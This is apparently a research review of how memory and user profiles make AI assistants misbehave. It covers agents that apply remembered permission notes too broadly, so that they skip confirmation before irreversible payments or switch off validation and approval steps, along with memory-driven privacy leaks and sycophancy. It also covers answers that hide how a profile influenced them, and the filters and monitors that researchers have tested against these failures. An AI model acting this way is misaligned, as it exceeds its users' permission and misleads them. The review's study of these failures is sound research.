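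Transcripts lose this advantage when the agent has to apply a batch of supposedly reviewed decisions, one of which is harmful. In these 47 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either kind of memory, and both Opus models acted unsafely slightly more often with transcripts than with notes. Liang and colleagues don't know why. Perhaps an agent is already inclined to proceed when told that somebody has reviewed the batch, so even a weak reminder of the user's impatience is enough to make it act.

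A developer could not prevent unsafe actions just by reading the notes and deleting the broad ones. Notes at or below the middle of the scale still led to unsafe actions 79.1% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the broadest. GPT-5.6, the only model outside the Claude family, wrote a standing rule in only 15% of its permission notes, yet its notes increased unsafe actions in every comparison. Wording does make some difference. When Sonnet 4.6 already had a long profile of the user in memory, it wrote fewer standing rules, and its unsafe actions fell from 80.1% to 52.8%. An audit of the text would therefore catch some dangerous notes but miss many others, and developers would have to test the agent's behaviour to find the rest.

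The experiments show that agents can apply a remembered preference where it does not belong, but not how often this happens to users. Liang and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke the failure, scripted the earlier sessions and gave the agent the relevant memory every time. A deployed agent has many memories and may never retrieve the one about confirmation. The tasks were short, and five of the six models came from one company. With notes, the rate of unsafe actions ranged from 5% to 80% across models, so no single rate would describe agents in general.

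### What happens as memory grows

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes how a preference for fast checkout, repeated over many purchases, can turn into permission to buy without asking. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) looked for similar drift in simulated everyday conversations of 24 turns with OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps its memory in text files. With all four models tested, routine conversations alone led to stored changes that loosened confirmation, widened the use of tools or gave the agent more independence. However, they scored the stored text, which the Memory Trap results suggest is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

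Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, measured behaviour over much longer histories. When they ran an email assistant on an Enron mailbox from the period before the company collapsed, violations rose with and without memory because the emails became more sensitive. Counting violations over time could not isolate the effect of memory, so they froze the memory after every 200 interactions and gave the agent the same 40 requests each time, without saving its answers. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the same model answered safely without memory and the unsafe content could be traced to what the agent had retrieved.

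Most of these failures involve facts about other people, but as with a misplaced preference, the agent applies something it remembers where it does not belong. In a medical practice, for instance, an assistant might use one diabetic patient's records in a reply to another. In a different case, a memory system merged two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a range. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000.

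When the requests stayed the same, the rate of memory-induced violations generally rose as the memory grew. It reached 30% to 50% in two artificial workplaces for systems that search widely through old material, and often stayed between 10% and 20% for a system that keeps only recent messages. The trend largely persisted after past interactions were shuffled, so the amount stored seems to matter more than the order.

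These rates don't show how often violations occur in ordinary use, because the team chose requests that had already caused a violation in a pilot run. A random set of requests showed the same trend at lower rates. The automated judge was also too strict. In a human audit, only 81 of the 161 violations it attributed to memory were real. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that such errors raise the measured rates at every memory length without changing the trend. But errors in which the judge misclassified a person's own data as somebody else's may become more common as memory grows, because there is more of that person's data to retrieve.

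A second experiment searched the agents' output for planted strings instead of relying on a judge. Researchers put unique strings, serving as passwords, in the files of two tool-using agents. The agent's memory held a workflow note that would expose them, plus up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated developer chat. Exposure increased with the amount of chat in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent pointed out the problem. Each test used only 20 workflows, so small differences between the exposure curves are not reliable. In the Memory Trap experiments, by contrast, adding about 1,200 characters on unrelated interests changed the rate of unsafe actions by at most five points, so irrelevant memories may matter only in large amounts.

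### Personal details that nobody asked for

A more common and milder failure is an answer that needlessly mentions something about the user. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,700 test questions for 20 users with long conversation histories. In one, a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. On questions like this, GPT-4o-mini without memory scored 99.9 out of 100 for avoiding needless personal references. It scored 77.6 with a simple search over past conversations and 38.0 with MemU, a more elaborate memory system.

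Across all models and memory systems, overall scores were 26.2% to 61.1% lower with memory than without. This comparison favours the agent without memory, which can't mention the user's cooking because it doesn't know about it. Over half the questions also test whether answers to related questions resemble one another, a similarity some users would not mind. The study's analysis of the models' internals is more informative. Memory systems returned entries even when nothing stored was relevant, and the models gave those entries more than twice as much attention per token as the question.

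*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can ignore irrelevant memories and still use relevant ones. Each of 18 models received a short list of facts about a user and a question. The median failure rate was 53% on 200 questions where a model could wrongly apply facts from one area of the user's life to another. It was 97.8% on 200 questions that tested whether stored beliefs would bias an objective answer, and 16.5% on 100 questions that required the memory.

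These failure rates are high partly by design. A search procedure looked for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and on the first two sets a model failed a question if any one of three answers was bad. The differences between models are therefore more useful than the rates themselves. GPT-4o let irrelevant facts into only 13% of cases, but it also failed 53% of the questions that needed memory, so it may simply have used memory less. Claude Opus 4.5 let irrelevant facts into 18% of cases and failed only 2% of the questions that needed memory, so a model can evidently ignore most irrelevant facts and still use the relevant ones.

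When an agent can take actions, misapplying a remembered preference can cause harm as well as annoyance. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 105 tests to check whether a remembered trait would change how an agent set up a professional tool. For example, an agent might switch off validation, logging or an approval step because it remembers that the user likes things done quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 22.9% of the tests without memory and between 77.1% and 91.4% with it, depending on the memory system.

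### Recording where a preference applies

The obvious remedy is to store each preference with its scope. Liang and colleagues suggest training agents to record the task, the occasion and who gave permission. *MemBubble* (2026) includes a check that compares each note with the conversation it came from. If a user once asked for a piece of code in ANSI C, the check rejects a note that the user prefers ANSI C. *EvoMemState* (2026) adds rules about which records should decide a question. In its example, a user leans towards the Atlas system but a procurement assessment favours Cygnus, and a rule gives the assessment priority.

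An agent may misapply a preference even when its memory records the scope correctly. *HabitusMem* has a field for scope, and it recorded the condition on a preference correctly in all ten test memories. An agent based on DeepSeek still answered only two of ten questions correctly when the condition did not hold. Ten questions is a small sample, but the result matches the Memory Trap finding that agents apply even narrow notes too broadly. *PairPref* (2026) directly tests whether agents can tell when a preference applies, by keeping the preference and the request the same and changing only the situation.

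A simpler method is to sort the notes by area of life before the model reads them. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) grouped PersistBench's memories under headings such as health and finance, and let a model add new headings. This reduced the misuse of irrelevant memories by an average of 8.8 percentage points, from 56.2%, and models became slightly better at using relevant ones. It barely reduced agreement with stored beliefs. It would probably not help with "do not ask for confirmation" either, because that note doesn't fit naturally under any heading.

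### Filtering, monitoring and undoing

A system can also withhold memories that are not relevant to the request. The simplest filter admits only memories whose embeddings are similar enough to the request's. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a strict threshold cut the misuse of irrelevant memories from 50% to 0%, but failures to use relevant ones rose from 20% to 97%. When a language model selected the memories instead, misuse fell less, from 50% to 31%, but failures to use relevant memories rose only from 19% to 27%.

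Zhang and colleagues' filter, MemGate, tries to correct the measure of similarity itself. For a request with embedding q and a memory with embedding v, a small network produces a list g of numbers between 0 and 1, and the filter ranks memories by

S = q · (v ⊙ g) / (‖q‖ ‖v ⊙ g‖),

where ⊙ multiplies the lists number by number. Suppose q = (1, 1, 0) and v = (0, 1, 1), so that they overlap only in the second number. Their ordinary similarity is 0.50. If the network judges this overlap to be misleading and sets g = (1, 0.1, 1), the similarity drops to 0.07, and the memory will probably lose its place to another. The network learned from 1,640 artificial examples of suitable and unsuitable memories.

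MemGate cut the misuse of irrelevant memories from 27.0% to 3.5% with OpenClaw and GPT-4o-mini, and failures to use relevant ones from 14.3% to 6.7%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it cut failures on the tool settings to between 25.7% and 28.6%, close to the rate without memory. Failures on that test fell only from 62.9% to 54.3% for GPT-4o-mini with OpenClaw, and its agreement with stored beliefs barely changed. Zhang and colleagues did not test notes that agents had made too broad themselves. A filter can keep such a note out of a payment task, but it can't restore the missing context if it lets the note through.

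Al-Tawaha and colleagues add a monitor that runs after memories are retrieved and before the agent answers. It compares the people and details in the request with those in the retrieved memories and predicts whether the answer will be unsafe. If so, the system can drop the suspect memories, answer without memory or send the case for checking. The monitor caught 97.0% of memory-induced violations in the medical practice and 98.4% in a university registrar's office. Judging by its published scores, only about 54% and 40% of its alarms were correct, respectively, and it was trained on violations labelled by the same over-strict judge.

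Xu and colleagues intervene earlier, when the agent saves its memory. After each conversation, a second model reviews the changes and reverses those it judges risky. This brought their harm score close to zero for all four models, but it also often reversed safe changes, so users would have to repeat those preferences.

Liang and colleagues also propose, but have not tested, a rule that the software around the agent should ask the user before the agent takes an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. This rule would have stopped the $1.2 million payment whatever was in the note. But deleting a to-do file is also irreversible, so unless the rule accounts for the stakes, it would bring back the question the user objected to.

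## Does knowing the user make an assistant more likely to agree?

What an assistant knows about a user can change its opinions as well as its actions. Suppose a cancelled flight strands two friends at a French airport for 17 hours. One has a European visa and goes to a free hotel. The other has no visa and has to stay in a noisy, brightly lit area with nowhere to sit. He is upset, and the friend who left asks an assistant, "Was I wrong?" If the assistant knows that the user takes criticism badly, it might sympathise about the delay before saying that leaving the friend alone was unkind. This is ordinary tailoring, because the assistant adapts its tone to the user but gives the same judgement it would give anyone else.

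The scenario comes from Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, who distinguish two ways an assistant can go further than that. Agreement sycophancy protects the user's self-image, for example by telling the traveller that they did nothing wrong. Perspective sycophancy mirrors the user's outlook and needn't involve praise or agreement. An assistant might explain tax policy to a conservative in conservative terms without saying that conservatives are right. Mirroring is harder to call a fault because some users would find such an explanation clearer. Jain and colleagues accept that how much is too much depends on one's values.

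Agreement isn't always a fault either, because users are often right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) therefore counts agreement only when the prompt implies a false belief:

g(x, y) = 1[x implies a false belief] · A(x, y),

where A is 1 if response y agrees with the user and 0 otherwise. This works for facts but not for a question like the traveller's. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, use a broader test, which is whether the assistant endorsed a claim, preference or self-assessment when it should have corrected, qualified or resisted it.

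### Why training on approval favours agreement

If people even slightly prefer responses that agree with them, a reward model trained on their choices will give agreement a higher score. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how strong this preference is in three human preference datasets, using a language model to grade how much each response agreed with the user.

In Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, users preferred the more agreeable response in 28.4% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. The rest were ties. In HH-RLHF, a collection of crowdworkers' choices published by Anthropic, the figures were 35.5% and 24.9%. In Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries, the split was almost even, at 15.8% and 14.3%.

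Some of this agreement was deserved. When users made correct factual claims, the gap in Chatbot Arena was 14.2 points. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but slightly negative in Community Alignment. Raters' preference for agreement therefore seems to depend a lot on who they are and what they think their job is.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. That describes the data fairly, but training can enlarge a small preference. Under the formula that Slocum and colleagues proved, with β at 0.1 and two responses that differ only in agreeableness, Chatbot Arena's ratio of 28.4 to 19.8 becomes odds of about 37 to 1 for the more agreeable response. Even Community Alignment's ratio becomes 2.7 to 1. The actual effect should be much smaller because real responses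 differ in many other ways, but a weak preference in the data is still not much reassurance that a trained model won't flatter.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users who tried the update before release had seemed to like it, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI also reported that memory had made the problem worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

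Language models now do some of the rating, and the instructions they are given can have the same effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a judge whose instructions stressed values such as empathy or social harmony. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than with instructions that played those values down. However, the team had chosen these values from 3,602 candidates as likely to have this effect, and values picked at random raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

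A model trained in this way generally tends to agree with users, but it can only agree with a view it knows about. Without a profile or memory, it has to infer the user's view from the question. A profile or memory can provide this information even when the question is neutral, and can also indicate how much the user would mind being contradicted.

### Two weeks of real conversations

Most tests of sycophancy use short, invented prompts. Jain and colleagues asked 38 students at American colleges to use a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an assistant. Over two weeks, the students sent an average of 90 messages each, on subjects from dairy calves to anime.

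The team then put ten questions like the traveller's to five models. They took the scenarios from a Reddit forum where readers judge whether the poster behaved badly, and chose ones in which readers had decided that the poster did. GPT-4o marked a reply as sycophantic only if the reply didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Its labels matched the majority label of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

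Each model answered without context and with each of three kinds of context: unrelated conversations generated by ChatGPT, the student's own conversations, and a memory profile of at most 20 sentences about the student's personality. The table shows the rate of sycophantic replies without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, with each kind of context. An asterisk marks statistically significant changes.

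| Model | No context (%) | Unrelated conversations | Own conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | −0.6 | +2.1 | +32.7* |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73 | +5.3* | +4.5* | +16.4* |
| GPT-5.1 | 41 | −8.8* | +4.9 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +9.2* | +11.7* | +45.0* |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +15.2* | +24.7* | −6.3 |

The memory profile had the largest effect in three of the five models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate rose by 45 points, from 30% to roughly 75%. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five, showed no significant increase with any kind of context.

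Knowing the user better does not seem to explain why the models agreed more. Jain and colleagues asked the students how accurately Claude and GPT-4.1 Mini had described their personalities, and accuracy made no significant difference to agreement. Unrelated conversations with no user in them had about the same effect as real ones on GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini. Only the memory condition included an instruction to respond based on the user's personality traits, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the information itself. Giving the models another student's profile with the same instruction would have tested this.

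Llama's figures are also less reliable than the other models' figures. Llama often produced gibberish when given long contexts, so the team dropped 55% of the unrelated contexts and 38% of the students' conversations for that model.

It is also unclear whether the replies were wrong. The Reddit readers judged long, detailed posts, but the models saw versions of at most about 100 words, which ChatGPT had rewritten to remove any sign of whether the writer felt guilty. One user wanted some quiet after work, and another asked a friend to wear a hairnet because of hair in the food. Many sensible people would tell both that they did nothing wrong, so the rates without context may overstate sycophancy. The changes when context was added are harder to dismiss, because the question stayed the same and only the information about the user differed.

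Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test deals with some of these problems. They wrote 3,298 messages for 953 invented users, labelled each message in advance by whether the user's claim deserved agreement, and tested 14 models on them. Placing a matching profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. Jain and colleagues' memory profile raised it by about 18 points on average, so the typical effect is probably well below the headline figure for Gemini. Conversations that revealed a user's personality also raised agreement, even when they came from a different user, while long analytical text with no personality in it lowered agreement slightly. The social character of the context therefore seems to matter, as well as the information it contains about the person asking.

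### Mirroring a user's politics

Jain and colleagues tested mirroring by asking Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten subjects, such as immigration or taxes. The students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation matched their own views, without knowing whether the model had access to their conversations when it wrote the explanation.

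Access to the students' conversations made no significant difference overall, but it did when the model could infer the student's politics. Students whose views the model described very accurately rated the explanations closer to their own views than students whose views it couldn't infer, by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.25 for GPT-4.1 Mini. This makes sense, because a model can praise anyone but can reflect someone's views only if it can infer them. One student had talked only about statistics, programming and similar topics, and one of the models declined to guess their politics.

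The size of this effect is uncertain. A student who rates generously might call both the description and the explanations accurate, and the statistical model doesn't fully account for that. But the difference between the two explanations a student saw for each subject also tended to grow with the AI model's understanding of the student, which generosity alone would not explain.

A model can therefore agree more without mirroring more. Whether mirroring then changes what users believe is a separate question.

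### Advice, debate and plain facts

A reply can be warmer without being less honest. Kelley and Riedl (2026) measured warmth and honesty separately in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They wrote 500 short profiles from random combinations of traits such as age, income, education and personality, and gave them to nine models. A judge model then compared replies with and without a profile, so a result of 50% means the profile made no difference.

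On questions asking for personal advice, the reply with a profile was more emotionally validating in 65.8% of pairs and more hedged in 70.0%. But it was more accepting of how the user had framed the problem in only 26.8%, so models with a profile were more likely to question that framing. On moral dilemmas from the same kind of Reddit forum, the replies again became warmer and more hedged, but the profile had no consistent effect on how much they blamed the user.

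In debates, the model defended a position and the user said they strongly agreed or disagreed with it. The reply written with a user profile was more open to the user's position in 70.4% of pairs. Kelley and Riedl attribute the contrast to the model's role, arguing that an adviser uses personal details to diagnose the problem, while a peer uses them to avoid conflict.

They tested one model, Qwen3 235B, to check whether the extra text alone caused the effect. One or two sentences of demographic information had an effect, but a description of Washington, DC, of similar length did not. This is clearer evidence than the unrelated conversations gave, at least for that model.

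The explanation by roles is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. In the debate tests, the judge measured openness by looking for hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps", but in the advice tests such hedging counted only as tone. The debate result may therefore show another change in tone rather than a loss of independence. The advice and debate tests also used different questions and measures, so nobody has yet changed only the role while keeping the question the same. Disputing a user's framing isn't always a sign of independence either, since a personality profile may simply give the model more to comment on about the person.

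A longer test directly measured whether the model gave up its position. Qwen3 235B defended a position for ten rounds against a second copy of itself, which played the user. Giving the defender the user's profile didn't by itself make it change sides more often. It did so only when the opponent also based its rebuttals on personal experience, family and feelings. The pattern was the same when the user wanted something that would undermine their own long-term goal, such as reasons to buy something they were trying to save for. Kelley and Riedl didn't test the personal rebuttals without a profile, so the rebuttals alone might have had the same effect.

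Profiles mattered least for questions with a correct answer. Kelley and Riedl asked 999 questions in law and philosophy and had the user insist on a wrong answer. This lowered accuracy by an average of 14 points in philosophy and 15 in law without a user profile, and by 15 and 16 points with one.

A description of the user fairly reliably makes a model's replies warmer and less direct, but it doesn't consistently make the model sycophantic. The model's judgement can become more independent or much less so, depending on the model, the task and the accompanying instructions. These profiles also contained no opinion on the question at hand, though stored memories often include one.

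### Memories that contain a mistake

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the memory contains a user's mistaken belief about something the user later asks. In one simulated conversation, a user claims that adenine pairs with uracil in DNA, when it pairs with thymine, and keeps insisting after the assistant politely corrects them. A model then answers a multiple-choice question on the subject, given either a transcript of the conversation or a commercial memory system's notes on it.

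The team counted a reply as sycophantic if the model chose the user's wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly without context. The test used 398 science and medicine questions and 200 moral questions on which people had broadly agreed about the right action. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic replies for two of the three memory systems.

| Model | Science: transcript | Science: Mem0 | Moral: transcript | Moral: Mem0 | Moral: Zep |
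|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 41.0 | 17.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 40.2 | 15.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 3.5 | 14.4 | 6.4 | 55.3 | 21.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.7 | 7.7 | 16.2 | 69.8 | 31.8 |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 9.1 | 46.7 | 17.3 |

Bensal and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.6's rate on moral questions rose 25-fold with Mem0, from 1.6% to 40.2%. The multiple is large mainly because the starting rate was so low. Kimi K2.5's rate rose only about fourfold but reached 69.8%. On science questions, Sonnet's rate a little more than doubled, from 3.0% to 6.8%.

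The gap between the subjects may be partly due to the kind of belief each note records. A note that a user thinks adenine pairs with uracil plainly records a mistake. A note about how a user thinks people should behave looks much more like a preference, and a model could treat it as a value to respect. Following it would still give a poor answer to someone who wants to know which action is right.

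Very little text was enough to cause this. On the moral questions, Mem0 supplied an average of 1.3 notes, or 47 tokens, per question. The problem is that Mem0 mostly records what the user said, so its notes keep the user's belief but omit the assistant's correction. When the simulated assistant criticised the user's mistake instead of supporting it, the rate with Mem0 fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. With Zep, which also keeps some of what the assistant said, it fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user eventually accepted the correction, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9%.

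How the information was presented also mattered. Models gave sycophantic replies to 31.2% of moral questions when the usual memory prompt contained notes, and to 21.4% when it contained the full transcript instead, still labelled as memories. With the same transcript in a minimal prompt, the rate was 12.6%. Models evidently give more weight to text when the prompt presents it as something to remember about the user.

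Models also followed users' correct beliefs. When the user had been right and the model wrong, the model answered about 87% of moral questions correctly with memory systems, compared with 72% with a transcript. Bensal and colleagues attribute both effects to the same mechanism, so simply making a model rely less on memory would also remove helpful corrections.

However, a full transcript can also make an assistant more likely to agree with a user's mistake. *MemSyco-Bench* includes factual questions, such as whether the Great Wall is visible from space, for which the user's history contains a common misconception. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the user's belief in 18.7% of cases without memory, 32.7% with the full dialogue, and between 32.0% and 42.7% with seven memory systems. Most of the increase in the better memory systems therefore came from having the history at all. One possible reason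 these results differ from Bensal and colleagues' is that their transcripts normally included a correction. When their assistant supported the mistake instead, the rate with a transcript rose from 6.1% to 15.5% on moral questions.

Better retrieval won't solve the problem on its own either. In another part of *MemSyco-Bench*, a user's stored preference conflicts with verified evidence, for example when a favourite laptop has worse specifications than another. The memory system A-Mem gave Qwen3-8B both the preference and the evidence every time, but the model answered correctly in only 25.9% of cases. This also explains why the relevance filters and category headings tried elsewhere barely reduced agreement with stored beliefs, since a mistaken belief about DNA, for example, is highly relevant to a question about DNA.

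### Profiles written to contradict the answer

The stakes are higher when the assistant is doing paid work. In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) gave models questions about company accounts together with a user profile. They showed a language model the correct answer and told it to write a realistic profile that was likely to lead the assistant away from that answer. They also tested harmless profiles, such as one of a user who likes short answers in US dollars.

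The table shows accuracy on FinanceBench, where the model receives the relevant documents. The last two columns show attempts to limit the damage from misleading profiles, either by having another model remove biased information or by labelling the profile with a reliability score of 0.05.

| Model | No profile (%) | Harmless profile (%) | Misleading profile (%) | With filter (%) | With reliability score (%) |
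|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 83 | 49 | 67 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89 | 83 | 55 | 71 | 83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 83 | 24 | 61 | 47 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 79 | 85 | 27 | 60 | 42 |

The harmless profiles changed accuracy by at most about six points, so having a profile was not itself the problem. The misleading ones lowered it by 34 to 59 points for these four models. Open disagreement lowered accuracy less for most models. When a user rejected GPT-5.2's answer and proposed a wrong one, its accuracy stayed at 87%. A model can apparently learn to resist a user who argues and still follow a profile that only describes what the user thinks.

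Users might not notice, either. When a misleading profile led GPT-5.2 to a wrong answer, the answer didn't mention the profile's influence 76% of the time. For Opus 4.5, the figure was 58%.

These are worst cases by design, and the sample profiles suggest that some of the "errors" are defensible. In one profile, an analyst who can approve or reject AI tools has complained about assistants that calculate a growth rate above 18%. Changing a calculation for that reason is clearly sycophantic. But in another, the user's team uses its own simplified formula to calculate how long Amazon takes to pay its suppliers. An assistant that uses this formula is following a reasonable preference about method. The best answer would probably name the formula and also give the standard figure, so it makes sense that Zhao and colleagues measured disclosure as well as accuracy.

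### What the remedies cost

Neither of their remedies restored full accuracy in every model. In the four models above, filtering recovered about half to two-thirds of the accuracy lost to misleading profiles. The reliability score worked very well for Opus 4.5 but not at all for the small GPT-5 Nano, which went from 47% to 46%. Fine-tuning a model on examples with misleading profiles raised its accuracy by only two points. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure how often the filter removes preferences the assistant should follow, such as a legitimate house formula.

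In *MemSyco-Bench*, telling DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only where appropriate raised its accuracy by 31.6 points on conflicts between memory and evidence when it had the full dialogue. But the same instruction lowered its accuracy by 13 to 21 points on tasks where it should have used the user's preferences. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average performance with every memory method tested, by between 9.9 and 27.7 points. The researchers think the question reinforced the answer that memory had already shaped.

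Bensal and colleagues found remedies that need fewer resources by changing what the memory contains. They compared three changes to Mem0, using GPT-5.2, and separately tested how well the model recalled facts from long conversations with each change.

| Version of Mem0 | Sycophantic on moral questions (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.0 | 73.6 |
| Warning that memories may be mistaken | 26.5 | 72.6 |
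| Assistant's messages included | 20.3 | 75.2 |
| Summary of the whole conversation | 12.8 | 75.7 |

The summaries were about as short as ordinary notes, so the improvement didn't come from giving the model more text. Much of the extra agreement therefore seems to come from how current systems write their notes, and developers could avoid it without giving up memory. But these figures measure recall rather than how well the model follows preferences, so they don't rule out a drawback like the one in *MemSyco-Bench*.

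Neither of the two best versions is ready to use. The summaries have no way to reconcile new information with old, so contradictions would build up over months of use. Bensal and colleagues relabelled the assistant's messages as the user's so that Mem0 would keep them, but the notes then tended to combine a mistake and its correction into one confused opinion attributed to the user. They suggest keeping both sides of the conversation and recording who said what, but they haven't tested this.

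## Does a personalised assistant entrench its user's biases?

The claim that a personalised assistant entrenches its user's biases could mean that it shows the user fewer alternatives, that the user becomes more certain or more extreme, or that these effects grow over months of use. Researchers can check whether the assistant offers fewer alternatives by reading its answers. But an assistant can agree with its user without changing what the user believes, so researchers need experiments on people to find out whether beliefs change, and long experiments to find out whether the change builds up.

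### A small model of mirroring

The following model is only an illustration, but it helps to separate these claims. Let b be a balanced view of some question and v the user's view. After each conversation, the user moves a tenth of the way towards the assistant's answer a:

v_new = v + 0.1(a − v).

The answer is a mix of the balanced view and the user's own, where m is the amount of mirroring:

a = (1 − m)b + m·v.

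Each conversation then multiplies the gap between the user and the balanced view by 1 − 0.1(1 − m). After 20 conversations, 12% of the initial gap remains with no mirroring (0.9^20) and 67% with 80% mirroring (0.98^20). With full mirroring, the gap never changes. The user becomes more extreme only if the assistant exaggerates their view. For example, if its answers are always 20% further from the balanced view than the user is, the gap grows by 49% over 20 conversations.

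An assistant can preserve a bias just by failing to correct it. Surveying users before and after they used the assistant would show no change, so the harm would be visible only in comparison with people who got more balanced answers.

### Does the assistant leave things out?

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with a framework called PRISK. They asked each question with a user profile, with memories of earlier conversations, with both, and with neither. The profiles list ten attributes, such as age, profession, health and preferences. The memories are related to the question but don't help answer it.

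PRISK gives three scores out of 100, where higher is better. For irrelevant personalisation, a judge model checks whether the answer includes personal details unrelated to the question. For sycophantic bias, it checks how far the answer drifts towards the user's preferences or sides with a user who is clearly at fault.

To score preference narrowing, Wang and colleagues combined 50 invented people with 100 requests for advice and pooled all the options the models suggested, about 20 per request. They marked which options would be useful to each person, with a language model's help. The score is the share of these useful options that an answer includes, so leaving out options that don't suit the user doesn't lower it.

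The table compares answers without any user information to answers with both a profile and memories.

| Model | Irrelevant personalisation: without | With | Useful options included: without | With | Sycophantic bias: without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 86.0 | 87.4 | 35.1 | 76.2 | 20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 33.8 | 86.2 | 34.8 | 49.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4 | 21.5 | 71.3 | 22.1 | 55.1 | 0.4 |
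| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 49.6 | 80.0 | 37.3 | 99.8 | 39.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100 | 61.5 | 77.8 | 48.9 | 100 | 44.9 |

Across all 13 models, user information lowered scores by an average of 45.9 points for irrelevant personalisation, 41.7 for preference narrowing and 61.7 for sycophantic bias. Profiles lowered all three scores more than memories did.

The narrowing result is the most informative. As with OP-Bench, the comparison for irrelevant personalisation favours the model without a profile, but the comparison for narrowing should put that model at a disadvantage, because it doesn't know who is asking. It still included about twice as many of the options that would have been useful to that person. The options that models left out also varied with the user's gender, age and physical health, so the models weren't just giving shorter answers.

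The size of the effect is much less certain. Wang and colleagues also analysed 800 results statistically and estimated the profile's effect on useful options at −0.055. If that is on a scale from 0 to 1, it is a drop of 5.5 points, whereas the main results show an average drop of about 38 points with a profile alone. The judgement of what counts as useful is also fallible, although six human annotators agreed with it 84% of the time. A user may also prefer seven options with good explanations to sixteen in a bare list. Annotators' ratings of how useful the answers were didn't closely follow the measured changes in behaviour.

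Asking the model to consider first whether it needed the user's information removed many irrelevant details but did little to stop it narrowing the range of options it offered. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant personalisation rose from 15.6 to 91.0, but its score for useful options rose only from 30.6 to 38.9, compared with 83.0 without any user information. An answer can therefore be narrow even if it never mentions the user, and the user cannot see what is missing.

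In another test, Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in a user's profile, for example from favouring A to favouring B. This reversed the direction of 94.8% of the answers, which is good evidence that the models were following the stated preference. But no users read the answers in PRISK, so it can't measure whether anyone's beliefs change.

### Do users narrow their own questions?

The user's questions can also narrow what the assistant shows. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked 115 people to research a controversial topic, such as whether to cancel student debt. Some used an ordinary search engine and others a chatbot, both drawing on the same balanced set of documents. On a measure of how much people's queries favoured the view they already held, search engine users scored 1.5% and chatbot users scored 15% to 16%. People tended to write to the chatbot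 in longer, more expressive sentences, which left more room for their opinions.

The chatbot users' attitudes to the topic did not measurably change. But when everyone then read two new articles, one on each side, the chatbot users favoured the article that agreed with them by a wider margin.

A second experiment, with 223 people, compared this neutral chatbot with biased ones. When the chatbot was biased towards the user's own view, the score for one-sided queries was 42.9%, compared with 15.6% for the neutral one. People also moved 0.27 points further in the direction they already leaned, on a six-point scale, although the difference from the neutral chatbot narrowly missed statistical significance. They didn't rate this chatbot as significantly more biased than the neutral one. A chatbot biased against their view did not make their queries more balanced.

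These chatbots had no profile or memory of the user, but the one biased towards the user behaved roughly like an assistant that strongly mirrors its user. If such an assistant also learns from the user's questions, one-sided questions could make its later answers more one-sided.

### Do users become more certain or more extreme?

People can become more certain of a view without changing it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains this with an assistant that chooses examples to fit the user's hypothesis instead of drawing them from the world as it is.

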